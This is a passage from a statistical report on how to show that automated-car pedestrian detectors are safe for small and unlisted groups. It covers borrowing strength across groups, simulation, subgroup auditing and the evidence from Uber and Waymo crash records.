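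| Assumed spread between groups (standard deviation) | M | Estimated miss rate | 95% upper bound | Probability that the true rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 32% |
| 1 point | 100 | 2.5% | 5.2% | 12% |
| 3 points | 10 | 7.0% | 16% | 3% |
| No borrowing | 0 | 10% | 28% | Not defined |

The same 20 encounters give an estimate of 1.2% or 7%, depending on an assumption the testers made beforehand. The encounters can't show which assumption is right, because the chance of exactly two misses in 20 is similar under all three (1.7% under the strongest and 2.3% under the other two). The probabilities in the last column are Bayesian, so each is only as reliable as the assumption in its row.

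A hierarchical model estimates the spread from the groups' own results, so testers don't have to guess it. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, derive a common version:

estimate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and σ²/n is the variance due to chance in a rate based on n encounters. With a spread of one percentage point between groups, w is 0.17 for the wheelchair users and the estimate is again 2.5%. Testers can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance between groups, as Lum and colleagues do.

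With plenty of data on the other 19 groups, testers can learn how much those groups differ from one another, but they still have to assume that powered wheelchairs are no more unusual than the rest.

### Methods that borrow across groups

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use a prediction model's scores, not just whether its predictions were right. They fit a second statistical model of how scores vary with true outcome, group and other traits, and use it to calculate error rates for each group. With a pedestrian detector, the score could be the confidence of the best box on each person, so that people it barely detected would also count as evidence. But the worst misses, people on whom the detector draws no box, would have no score.

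Miller and colleagues simulated six ways in which a heart-risk model's scores might depend on patients' traits, and compared estimates from samples of up to 10,000 people with the true values in a population of five million. In all six, at least one version of the method was more accurate than using each group's data alone, and estimates for the smallest groups improved most. However, when traits interacted, a version that left out the interactions was less accurate than using each group's data alone for one of the three measures. They sensibly recommend checking the second model on held-out data from each group and abandoning it where it fits badly, but this check is weakest for the groups with the least data.

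Groups that combine several traits quickly become small. In a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 were women, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression for such groups. It uses each group's observed rate, size and traits, along with averages of other relevant factors, such as earlier hospital stays. The regression estimates each group's rate from separate contributions for race, age and sex, plus an adjustment for the particular combination. It penalises large contributions, so an adjustment supported by only a few people stays close to zero. For a detector, testers could estimate the rate for wheelchair users at night from the separate rates for wheelchair users and for night, even if they had hardly any recordings of the two together.

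Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 samples of 5,000 hospital admissions and compared estimates from the samples with the results for all 73,988 admissions. Structured regression was much more accurate than using each group's data alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. It also beat model-based metrics, whose confidence intervals were too narrow. The simple shrinkage formula above did about as well as structured regression.

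The confidence intervals improved less than the estimates. Structured regression narrowed them by at most 20%, the same gain as recording about 56% more people, so 20 encounters would be as informative as about 31 at best. For false negatives, the medical counterpart of misses, the intervals stayed wide and overlapped for most groups. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small to tell whether performance differed between groups, and warn against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

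They also tested whether traits combine to do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In 4,282 recordings used to test speech recognition, race and sex together seemed to have an extra effect. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and the evidence for the extra effect disappeared when the researchers counted each speaker once. Estimating a rate for wheelchair users at night from the separate effects of wheelchair use and night assumes that there is no such extra effect, and small samples can't rule one out.

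*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also borrows results from other organisations that use the same model. Each organisation supplies only each group's average result and size, so it doesn't have to share its recordings. The researchers trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. When they used a tenth of the data, borrowing across states typically halved the error in these estimates compared with using each group's data alone, and it helped in all but two of the 50. Data from even one other organisation made the estimates more accurate than the best method that used none.

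For cars, the most promising kind of borrowing seems to be between manufacturers that buy the same detector. One company would probably learn more about detecting powered wheelchairs from another company's encounters with them than from its own encounters with joggers. The companies would still have to check that differences in cameras, confidence thresholds and streets do not matter much.

### Why a lower average error can hide the dangerous group

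These tests measure error averaged over many groups. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of people in each of 19 groups and 5% in the twentieth, and testers record 40 encounters with each group. Even if the testers know the true spread between groups, the shrinkage formula gives a group's own observed rate a weight of only 35%. The table shows how far the estimates are from the true rates on average.

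| | Error without borrowing | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 safe groups | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| The unsafe group | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| All 20 groups | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

Shrinkage more than halves the average error, but only the estimates for the safe groups improve. For the unsafe group, the estimates become slightly less accurate and are now usually too low. This group's true rate is 5%, and its estimates average 5% without shrinkage and 2.2% with it.

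Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards showing less disparity, so it could make a model look fairer than it is. In the speech recognition data, structured regression also moved the highest and lowest group error rates towards the average, and moved them further when the researchers counted speakers instead of recordings.

Khodak and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at confidence intervals as well as estimates. That helps, but tests of these intervals also report averages across groups. For example, Herlihy and colleagues checked how often their intervals contained the true value across all 32 groups in the diabetes data. If the intervals always contained the true value for 31 groups and never did for the other one, they would still contain it 97% of the time overall.

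### Generated test data

Testers can also generate synthetic records for a small group rather than adjust its estimate. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) trains a generative model on the real test data, uses it to produce extra records for small groups, and runs the prediction model on those records. The extra records add no new facts about the group, but they can reduce the estimate's error because the generator learns how traits are related across everyone in the data and applies those patterns to the group's few members.

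The researchers tried this on medical and financial tables, not images. For groups that combined two traits, the average error in estimated accuracy fell from 20.3 to 11.9. Their comparison left out combinations with fewer than 100 records.

Errors for individual groups depended heavily on the generator. On census data divided by race, the best of three generators' estimates were off by about one percentage point for two groups that each made up 1% of the records, but by almost 18 points for a group that made up 9%. The other two generators' estimates for the two smallest groups were off by 26 to 38 points. The researchers choose a generator by how closely its records match real ones overall, and a group that makes up 1% of the data has little effect on that match.

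To show how uncertain an estimate is, van Breugel and colleagues train several synthetic-data generators and see how much the results differ. When a group had fewer than ten real records, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the team recommends collecting more data in such cases. Even close agreement between the generators would be weak evidence, since they all learn from the same few people and can share the same mistake.

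### Rendered pedestrians

For a pedestrian detector, testers would more likely use a graphics engine to draw people into a virtual street. Nobody has to label the images, because the testers already know where each person is. They can send a virtual toddler into the road and show the same scene with and without a wheelchair, which Yoldas and colleagues could not do with photographs. Van Breugel and colleagues list earlier work that used the driving simulator CARLA to test how well self-driving software works in different weather.

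Simulated test results are valid for a group only if the detector misses simulated members of the group about as often as real ones under the same conditions. Realistic-looking images don't guarantee this, because a neural network may respond to details that people don't notice. For example, if a simulator draws reflective strips as plain white cloth, without the glare of headlights, a car that fails to slow down for a real person in reflective clothing could pass the simulated test.

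Simulators are probably least accurate for rare groups, since their makers have the fewest real examples to copy. The number of images can also be misleading, because testers who render five wheelchair designs 100,000 times have still tested only five designs.

A miss in a simulator is a good reason to test the system with real people in the same situation, but a success is much weaker evidence until someone has compared the simulator with reality for that group.

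### Correcting many cheap results with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, makes this comparison part of the estimate. It combines many cheap results with a small number of reliable ones. The cheap results could come from a simulator, or from a large offline model that reviews ordinary traffic video and marks the people whom the car's detector missed. Testers check some of the encounters properly and use them to correct the rest:

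estimated miss rate = cheap miss rate in all encounters + average of (real result − cheap result) in the checked encounters

Each result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. If the offline model records many misses as detections, the correction is large, but the estimate is still right on average. The estimate is precise only if the offline results usually match the real ones.

Testers must choose the checked encounters at random from the encounters to which they apply the correction. If they use a simulator, they must also simulate each checked encounter with the same distance, lighting and clothing, and the full set of simulated encounters must have the same mix of situations as real streets.

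The correction also has to be estimated from data on the group itself. Suppose a simulator predicts that a detector misses 0.3% of wheelchair users, but the detector actually misses 20%. Testers check 3,000 random encounters, only three of which involve wheelchair users. The detector has a 51% chance of finding all three. Even if it misses one, the correction changes by only 0.03 percentage points. The corrected estimate is valid for pedestrians in general, but the simulated figure for wheelchair users remains far too low.

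Checking enough members of the group solves this, but the check still takes many real encounters because misses are rare. The true miss rate can't be higher than the simulated rate plus the rate of real misses that the simulator fails to predict. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of wheelchair users both in the simulator and on the road. To show that the true rate is below 1%, testers must show that unpredicted misses occur in fewer than 0.5% of encounters, which takes 598 real encounters without an unpredicted miss. The ordinary plan for such a detector needs 2,546 encounters, so a simulator that predicted every real miss would reduce the number by more than three quarters. If the simulator predicts only half of the real misses, testers have a 22% chance of completing 598 encounters without an unpredicted miss.

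### What medicine allows for children

Drug companies often want to use evidence from adults to support treating children with the same disease, because few children have it and regulators do not want them enrolled in unnecessary trials. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) sets out the international rules for doing this. A company first reviews how similar the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are in adults and children. It then lists what remains uncertain, plans studies to fill the gaps and checks its assumptions against the new data.

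The guideline treats similarity as a matter of degree. Depending on what is uncertain, a company may need only to show that children reach the same drug levels as adults, or it may need to run a full randomised trial. In limited circumstances, it needs no new data. The guideline also suggests looking for a narrower group in which the comparison holds. For example, heart failure mostly has different causes in adults and children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, is similar in both.

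Two of the reasons for borrowing data from adults in medicine are weaker for detectors. Drug trials expose children to experimental treatments, but testers can record children from a car with a human driver, so they have less reason to avoid doing so. Doctors can also compare blood markers or genetics to check whether a disease works the same way in children as in adults. There is no equally good way to establish that a neural network recognises toddlers as reliably as adults, other than testing it on toddlers.

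FDA's January 2026 draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, covers the statistics of borrowing from adults to children and between subgroups. It says that simple shrinkage between subgroups may be reasonable if they are exchangeable, roughly meaning that nobody has reason to predict which will do better. Adults and children are not exchangeable for detectors, since all eight research detectors missed children more often than adults. The draft suggests building known differences into the model and borrowing only for what remains. For a detector, those differences would include a person's height in the image and whether their legs are hidden.

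The draft also warns that adult results used at full weight may meet the success criteria on their own and outweigh the results of the trial in children. The same could easily happen with a detector. Suppose it misses 0.3% of adults, and testers treat this as equivalent to 1,000 encounters with children under six. Before they test any children, the calculation gives a 99.7% probability that the miss rate for young children is below 1%. If they then test 20 children and the detector misses two, the probability is still 97%. The FDA wants companies to report how many patients the borrowed information is equivalent to, and reviewers should be alarmed to see that borrowed encounters make up 98% of the total here.

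Testers can discount the adult data by counting each adult as, for example, a tenth of a child. They can also borrow adaptively, so that the adult data count for less when the children's results differ from them. One adaptive method starts with a 50% chance that the adult data apply to children and a 50% chance that they are irrelevant, in which case it treats every miss rate as equally likely. After the detector misses two children out of 20, the chance that the adult data apply and the probability that the detector meets the limit both fall to 4%.

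But if the detector finds all 20 children, the probability that it meets the limit rises to 96%, enough to pass a 95% threshold. A detector that misses 5% of young children would still find 20 in a row 36% of the time. The adaptive method protects children only when their results visibly conflict with the adult data, and 20 encounters are often too few to reveal a conflict.

The FDA accepts that borrowing usually raises the false positive rate, and it does not require every trial that borrows to keep the rate at the normal level. This is defensible for a rare childhood disease, where the alternative may be no usable trial, and the agency says Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare or pediatric conditions. It also wants a company to explain why it needs to borrow. A car manufacturer that could recruit more wheelchair users would struggle to meet that requirement.

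### What borrowed evidence can decide

Borrowing is most useful for choosing what to test next. If testers rank groups by their observed miss rates, the smallest groups cluster at both ends of the list, because one miss in five encounters counts as 20% and none counts as zero. Shrinkage makes the ranking less erratic. But testers should rank groups by the probability that their miss rate exceeds the limit, not by the estimated rate, as this example with an overall miss rate of 1% and a spread of one percentage point shows.

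| Group | Misses | Estimated miss rate | Probability that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered wheelchairs | 2 in 20 | 2.5% | 88% |
| Handcycles | No encounters | 1.0% | 37% |
| Walking frames | 10 in 2,000 | 0.5% | Under 1% |

Powered wheelchairs come first. Nobody has tested a handcycle, so the estimate for handcycles is just the overall average and looks unremarkable. Handcycles should come next because of the 37%.

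Passing a group requires data from that group, and no method of borrowing data from elsewhere can avoid this while keeping the risk of false certification at 5%. Suppose a rule passes a group after n encounters without a miss, provided that the detector did well on other groups or in a simulator. A detector could do extremely well on those tests and still miss 1% of encounters with this group, which is exactly the limit. It would pass 82% of the time if n is 20 and 37% of the time if n is 100. Keeping the risk to 5% still takes the full 299 encounters.

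If testers cannot find 299 people from a group, they could combine results from several cities or manufacturers, provided that all tested the same version of the detector. Merging the group with a larger one is riskier, because the larger group's results can hide a failure in the smaller one. If testers find only 60 people and the detector misses none, they can report an upper bound of 4.9% and say they have not shown that the detector meets the limit. They can report a borrowed estimate beside that bound, along with the number of encounters it is equivalent to, but the estimate should not change the verdict.

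## How can groups that nobody listed be found and checked?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later labelled her mostly as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

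The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits, so it had to start braking about two seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking her for more than three seconds, so it would have passed a test that counts any detection as a success.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary of the investigation, gives the probable cause as the safety operator's distraction by a phone. But the operator was there because the software was expected to fail sometimes, and no demographic list would have predicted this failure. The 20-group plan above, for example, includes people pushing prams but not people pushing bicycles. The flaw was still there after Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times.

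Testers can look for unlisted groups by auditing every combination of recorded traits, limiting the miss rate among the worst-off fraction of people, or searching for clusters of failures. Each method can reveal such groups, but none can cover every conceivable group.

### How quickly combinations run out of people

Ten yes-or-no traits, such as being a child, using a wheelchair or wearing dark clothes, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 people, each trait occurs in 10% of them, and the traits are unrelated.

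| Traits a person has | Number of combinations | Average number of people in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 34,868 |
| 1 | 10 | 3,874 |
| 2 | 45 | 430 |
| 3 | 120 | 48 |
| 4 | 210 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 638 | Under 1 |

Only 56 of the 1,024 combinations would typically contain the 299 people needed for even the smallest test of a 1% limit. Real traits are often related, which changes the numbers, but most combinations will still be nearly empty.

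Testing each trait separately can overlook a problem that affects people with a combination of traits. Suppose a detector misses 10% of children in wheelchairs and 0.2% of everyone else. If one child in 50 uses a wheelchair, the detector misses 0.4% of all children. If one wheelchair user in 20 is a child, it misses 0.7% of all wheelchair users, so both groups meet the 1% limit.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a system accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the system accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, so it looks fair when checked by race alone or by sex alone.

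### Auditing every combination at once

Kearns and colleagues propose choosing a large family of groups, such as every combination of recorded traits. For every group, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its error rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below a chosen limit.

This guarantee is weak for small groups. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points, the miss rate can be up to one point above average for a group that makes up 10% of people, and up to ten points above for a group that makes up 1%. The detector could miss everyone in a group that makes up less than 0.1%.

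The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups. Going from 10 traits to 20 raises the number of combinations from about a thousand to about a million, but only doubles the number of people needed for a given precision. Rarity has a much larger effect, because that precision applies to the gap multiplied by the group's share. Under this bound, estimating the gap itself equally well in a group half as large takes four times as many people.

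Computing time can also be a problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is essentially as hard as learning to predict the system's decisions from people's traits. No known method can always do this quickly, even for simple combinations of traits. A computer can easily check 1,024 combinations one by one. But 40 traits, each of which can be present, absent or ignored, produce about 10¹⁹ groups, which is too many to check that way. Testers have to use search methods that usually work, and a badly treated group may still exist when such a search finds none.

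Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate simultaneous bounds for all the groups. Applied to miss rates, their method works roughly like this:

1. Choose the family of groups and calculate each group's observed miss rate.
2. Resample the test data and see how far each group's rate moves. Scale the movements so that the smallest groups don't dominate, and record the largest.
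3. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that the largest movement stays below 95% of the time.
4. Use that value, scaled back to each group's size, as the margin of error for every group.

With enough data, there is a 95% chance that every bound is correct. Unlike a simple correction for multiple tests, the method accounts for overlap between groups. In one example with 4,000 simulated observations, it gave bounds for 1,275 overlapping groups at once.

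Cherian and Candès also applied a looser version, which allows a small share of false alarms, to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had focused on race, but their audit of 6,781 people by race, sex and age flagged nearly every group of under-25s for having too many people wrongly labelled high-risk.

The bounds are much less useful for rare groups. Testers choose a size threshold, which is 1% of the data in the main examples. Among groups below that threshold, a group a tenth the size of another has a margin of error 100 times as wide. Ordinary sampling error would make it only about three times as wide.

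The guarantee also depends on large samples, a serious weakness when misses are rare. If a detector misses nobody in the test, every new sample drawn from the data also contains no misses, and the method gives every group an upper bound of zero. For a group of ten, the exact method gives a bound of 26% instead. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* replaces the repeated sampling with a faster calculation, but its guarantee also depends on large samples. Exact bounds with a correction for the number of groups are safer for a detector with very few misses.

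### Limiting the miss rate of the worst-off fraction

A detector's overall miss rate limits how high the miss rate can be in a group of a given size, even if nobody has defined that group. If a detector misses 0.1% of all people, no group that makes up at least 10% of them can have a miss rate above 1%. Even if everyone it missed belonged to a group making up exactly 10%, that group's miss rate would be 0.1% divided by 10%, or 1%.

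This simple bound is often too pessimistic. A detector that misses 0.5% of people in every group easily meets a 1% limit, but the bound can confirm this only for groups that make up at least half the population. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, get a tighter bound by using recorded traits, such as age, distance and lighting:

1. Choose the traits and the smallest group size of interest, for example 5% of people.
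2. On part of the test data, train a second model to predict the miss rate from those traits.
3. On the rest, average the predicted miss rate over the 5% of people for whom it is highest.
4. Correct this average using the detector's actual results, then swap the two parts of the data and repeat.

No group defined by those traits and containing at least 5% of people can have a higher average risk than the 5% with the highest true risk. Testers can also find the smallest group size for which the worst average risk stays within the 1% limit.

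Suppose people pushing bicycles make up 2% of encounters, and the detector misses 5% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. If the second model is accurate and testers have recorded who was pushing a bicycle, they get these results.

| Smallest group size considered | Highest possible average miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2% of encounters | 5.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 11% | 0.99% |
| 100% | 0.2% |

The testers could say that the limit is met for every group that is defined by the recorded traits and makes up at least 11% of encounters. With the simple bound, they could say this only for groups that make up about 20% or more.

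If nobody recorded who was pushing a bicycle, and the recorded traits are unrelated to it, the second model predicts a miss rate of 0.2% for everyone. The worst average is then 0.2% for every group size, so the detector looks safe for even the smallest groups. This is correct for groups defined by the recorded traits, but it doesn't show that the detector is safe for people pushing bicycles.

Recording more traits reduces this risk but makes the second model harder to train. If the model can't represent the true pattern of misses, more data won't remove the resulting error. Halving the smallest group size also doubles the error bound. Keeping the same precision then takes about four times as much data for simple models, and up to 16 times as much under the bound that Li, Namkoong and Xia give for complex ones such as neural networks. These bounds contain an unspecified constant, so testers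 can't use them directly to calculate how many encounters they need.

Li, Namkoong and Xia examine a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either alone. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set the smallest group size at 5%, the share of the rarest such group. Many of the pedestrian groups in this report are far smaller.

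### Searching for clusters of failures

Methods that search for failures, usually called slice discovery, look for what the people missed by the detector have in common. The shared feature has to be something other than having been missed, because a group of all the missed people would have a 100% miss rate but developers would learn nothing new from it.

A common approach is to use a neural network to convert each image into a long list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. An algorithm then looks for clusters of images on which the AI makes many errors, and a person or another model describes what those images share. This can reveal a group that nobody had thought of, but it isn't always clear what defines a cluster, as *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out.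 Developers who can't describe the group don't know whom to recruit for more training or test data.

These methods find interesting failures. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts used one to examine a car detector and found 13 clusters, including one that was mainly errors at an airport. The cluster with the most missed cars came mainly from streets where cars overlapped. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports coherent clusters of pedestrians in BDD100K, the street images that Wilson and colleagues used, but part of the evidence for coherence is sample pictures that readers have to judge for themselves. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark for object detection because existing ones did not label the groups that a search should find.

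Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid unclear clusters by choosing the traits first. An image-and-text model called CLIP labels each person by traits such as age and clothing, and an algorithm searches for combinations of labels with high error rates. The results are easy to understand, but the search can't find a group defined by a trait that nobody chose.

Labelling errors can also hide a problem. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people pushing bicycles and 0.2% of others, and only 40% of the people whom CLIP labels as pushing bicycles are really doing so. The miss rate in the labelled group is then:

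0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.2% ≈ 2.1%

Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for such errors, but the correction that takes less work assumes that the detector does equally well on people whom CLIP labels correctly and incorrectly. They found that this isn't always true. The assumption seems especially doubtful for people in deep shadow, who are hard for both systems to identify.

Slice discovery gives no guarantee about the groups it doesn't find, and it can find a group only if the test data include failures from that group. If a group makes up one in 10,000 encounters and the detector misses 10% of its members, testers need about 300,000 random encounters to be 95% sure of recording at least one miss. To be equally sure of recording five, which might be enough to notice a pattern, they need about 915,000.

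### Why a discovered group needs fresh data

Even among 20 groups, the one with the worst test result tends to look worse than it is, and searching more groups increases this exaggeration. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 1% in each of 1,024 separate groups, and testers record 100 people from each. There is a 97% chance that the detector misses five or more people in at least one group. If testers then record 100 new people from that group, the chance of five or more misses is only 0.3%.

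A developer who skips this check may also think a repair worked when it did nothing. After a change to the software, the group's miss rate on new people will probably fall back to about 1% whether or not the change helped. Sutariya and Petersen call it malpractice to choose which groups to test after seeing the results. Cherian and Candès recommend using one part of the data to find groups and a separate part to test them.

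In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They trained the model on 178,684 images and used another 22,263 to learn 15 groups from its predictions and CLIP image features. They assigned 22,281 separate test images to those groups and compared each group with the rest, correcting for multiple tests.

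Accuracy in the 15 discovered groups ranged from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 94% in groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and other illnesses. In 11 of the 15, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy in the rest of the data. In a group that contained many men with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

The 61% is less of a discovery than it seems, because it comes from a group whose main distinguishing feature was that the model had predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone in it. The search used the model's predictions, so it could form such a group even if it reflected nothing about the patients themselves. The lowest accuracy among the other groups it found was 76%, not far below the 80% for recorded groups. A search that used a pedestrian detector's confidence scores could similarly produce a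 group defined only by its low scores.

Some of the groups also remained unexplained. Two had similar recorded characteristics, but the model found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in poorly served groups to a specialist, even when nobody can say what those patients have in common. That kind of referral isn't possible for a car that must brake within a second or two. The results show that the differences were not just chance, but they do not show that the differences would appear at another hospital, because the test images came from the same collection as the other images.

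Naming groups in advance avoids the problems of searching for them, but a group can still have too few people to test reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using test data on 50,650 admissions and 158 groups named beforehand. Adu Bonsu calculated which groups had enough patients to reliably detect a meaningful difference between the models.

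| Groups defined by | Share with enough patients |
|---|---|
| One characteristic | 75% |
| Two characteristics | 31% |
| Three characteristics | 0% |

Heart patients aged 80 or over scored highest on an index combining patients' risk of death with the models' disagreement, but there were 581 of them, too few for a firm conclusion. No group met all the criteria for high priority.

Ranking the groups didn't help much either. The ranking on the test data had a correlation of only 0.03 with a ranking on separate data, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This may be partly because the second ranking left out the risk of death. But the method also gave false alarms for small groups. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, it reported a difference 61% of the time.

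Testers should therefore treat a group found by searching as a suspicion. They can describe it, recruit new people who fit the description, and test them as they would any other named group. If they can't describe it, they can still apply the same fixed sorting rule to new recordings, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

### What a certificate can cover

No finite test can show that a detector is safe for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues note that anyone can define a group afterwards as the people whom a system got wrong. A test of 100,000 random encounters also has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one encounter in 100,000. The detector could then find everyone in the test and still miss every member of that group.

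A certificate can therefore cover only named groups that each have their own test, and any group above a stated size. The simple bound gives the number of random encounters the system must complete without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that every group above a given size meets a 1% limit.

| Smallest group covered | Overall miss rate must be below | Encounters needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
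| 50% of encounters | 0.5% | 598 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 299,572 |

These encounters have to be a random sample of the ones that vehicles will have on real roads, so encounters with recruited volunteers don't count. The certificate also has to include where and when the sample was taken. Wheelchair users might make up 0.1% of encounters across a city but 2% near a rehabilitation clinic, so a certificate for groups above 1% could cover them near the clinic but not across the city.

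Once someone has named a rare group, such as people pushing bicycles, testers can recruit its members directly and need far fewer encounters.

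## Can crash records show safety for small groups?

Crash records can't yet show that automated cars are safe for small groups of pedestrians. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest published record. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93, but it doesn't report how many of the seven involved children, wheelchair users or people with dark skin. No operator publishes how many people from each group its cars pass, either. Records of those encounters would provide evidence about small groups much sooner than crash records can.

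### Why detection tests are not enough

A person the detector misses may not be harmed, for example if another sensor detects them or the car is going slowly enough to stop. A car can also hit someone it has detected, as Uber's did in Tempe.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old on 23 January 2026. The child was crossing between junctions in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, and had minor injuries. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports the company's account that the child stepped out from behind an SUV, and that the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under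 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h). By that account, an image benchmark would count the child as detected even though the car hit the child.

Waymo says its model shows that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction made a large difference. But the comparison starts from the situation the car was already in, and a careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing double-parked cars near a school. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026.

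Crash records reflect all of this because they count the harm itself, whatever caused or prevented it. But they arrive late and contain few events.

### How many miles it takes

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, makes the standard argument that serious crashes are too rare per mile for test driving alone to show that automated vehicles are safe before they go on sale. The vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

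The calculation for pedestrians requires the pedestrian death rate with human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.33 trillion miles of driving. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of state highway safety offices, projects that 6,732 of those killed were pedestrians. That is 0.20 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 495 million miles.

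The zero-failure rule works for miles as well as encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below the human one, it needs:

miles without a death = 3.0 / human deaths per mile

The last column of the table assumes about 200 million miles a year, Waymo's pace in the second quarter of 2026.

| Deaths counted | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed, with no deaths | Years needed |
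|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.10 | 272 million | 1.3 |
| All pedestrians | 0.20 | 1.5 billion | 7 |
| A group with 10% of pedestrian deaths | 0.020 | 15 billion | 73 |
| A group with 1% of pedestrian deaths | 0.0020 | 148 billion | 730 |

As with detection tests, a good system will often fail a test that allows no failures. A fleet that kills pedestrians half as often as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death. To give that fleet a 90% chance of passing, the test would have to cover about 12.6 billion miles and allow up to 17 deaths.

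The national rate includes motorways and country roads, where cars pass few pedestrians. Human drivers may well kill more pedestrians per mile in the city centres where robotaxis work, which would lower the mileage needed. A larger fleet would also shorten the wait, but even one 20 times the size of Waymo's would need more than 35 years to drive the mileage in the last row.

### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

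Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo publishes its miles and crashes every quarter but does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to compare them with the human rate. The company's peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found substantial reductions in crashes with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The quarterly figures, which use the same methods, cover almost five times as many miles.

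The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurer-funded body that ran the tests with reflective clothing, has made an independent comparison. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| | Waymo, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
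|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to the police |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 7 | 1 |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | About 4 |
| Difference | 93% fewer | 76% fewer |
| 95% confidence interval | 84% to 97% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |

Waymo marks its pedestrian result as statistically significant but gives no interval, so the interval in the table is calculated from the seven crashes, treating the 93 as exact. The IIHS result for pedestrians is inconclusive because it is based on a single crash. For crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 68% lower than for human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

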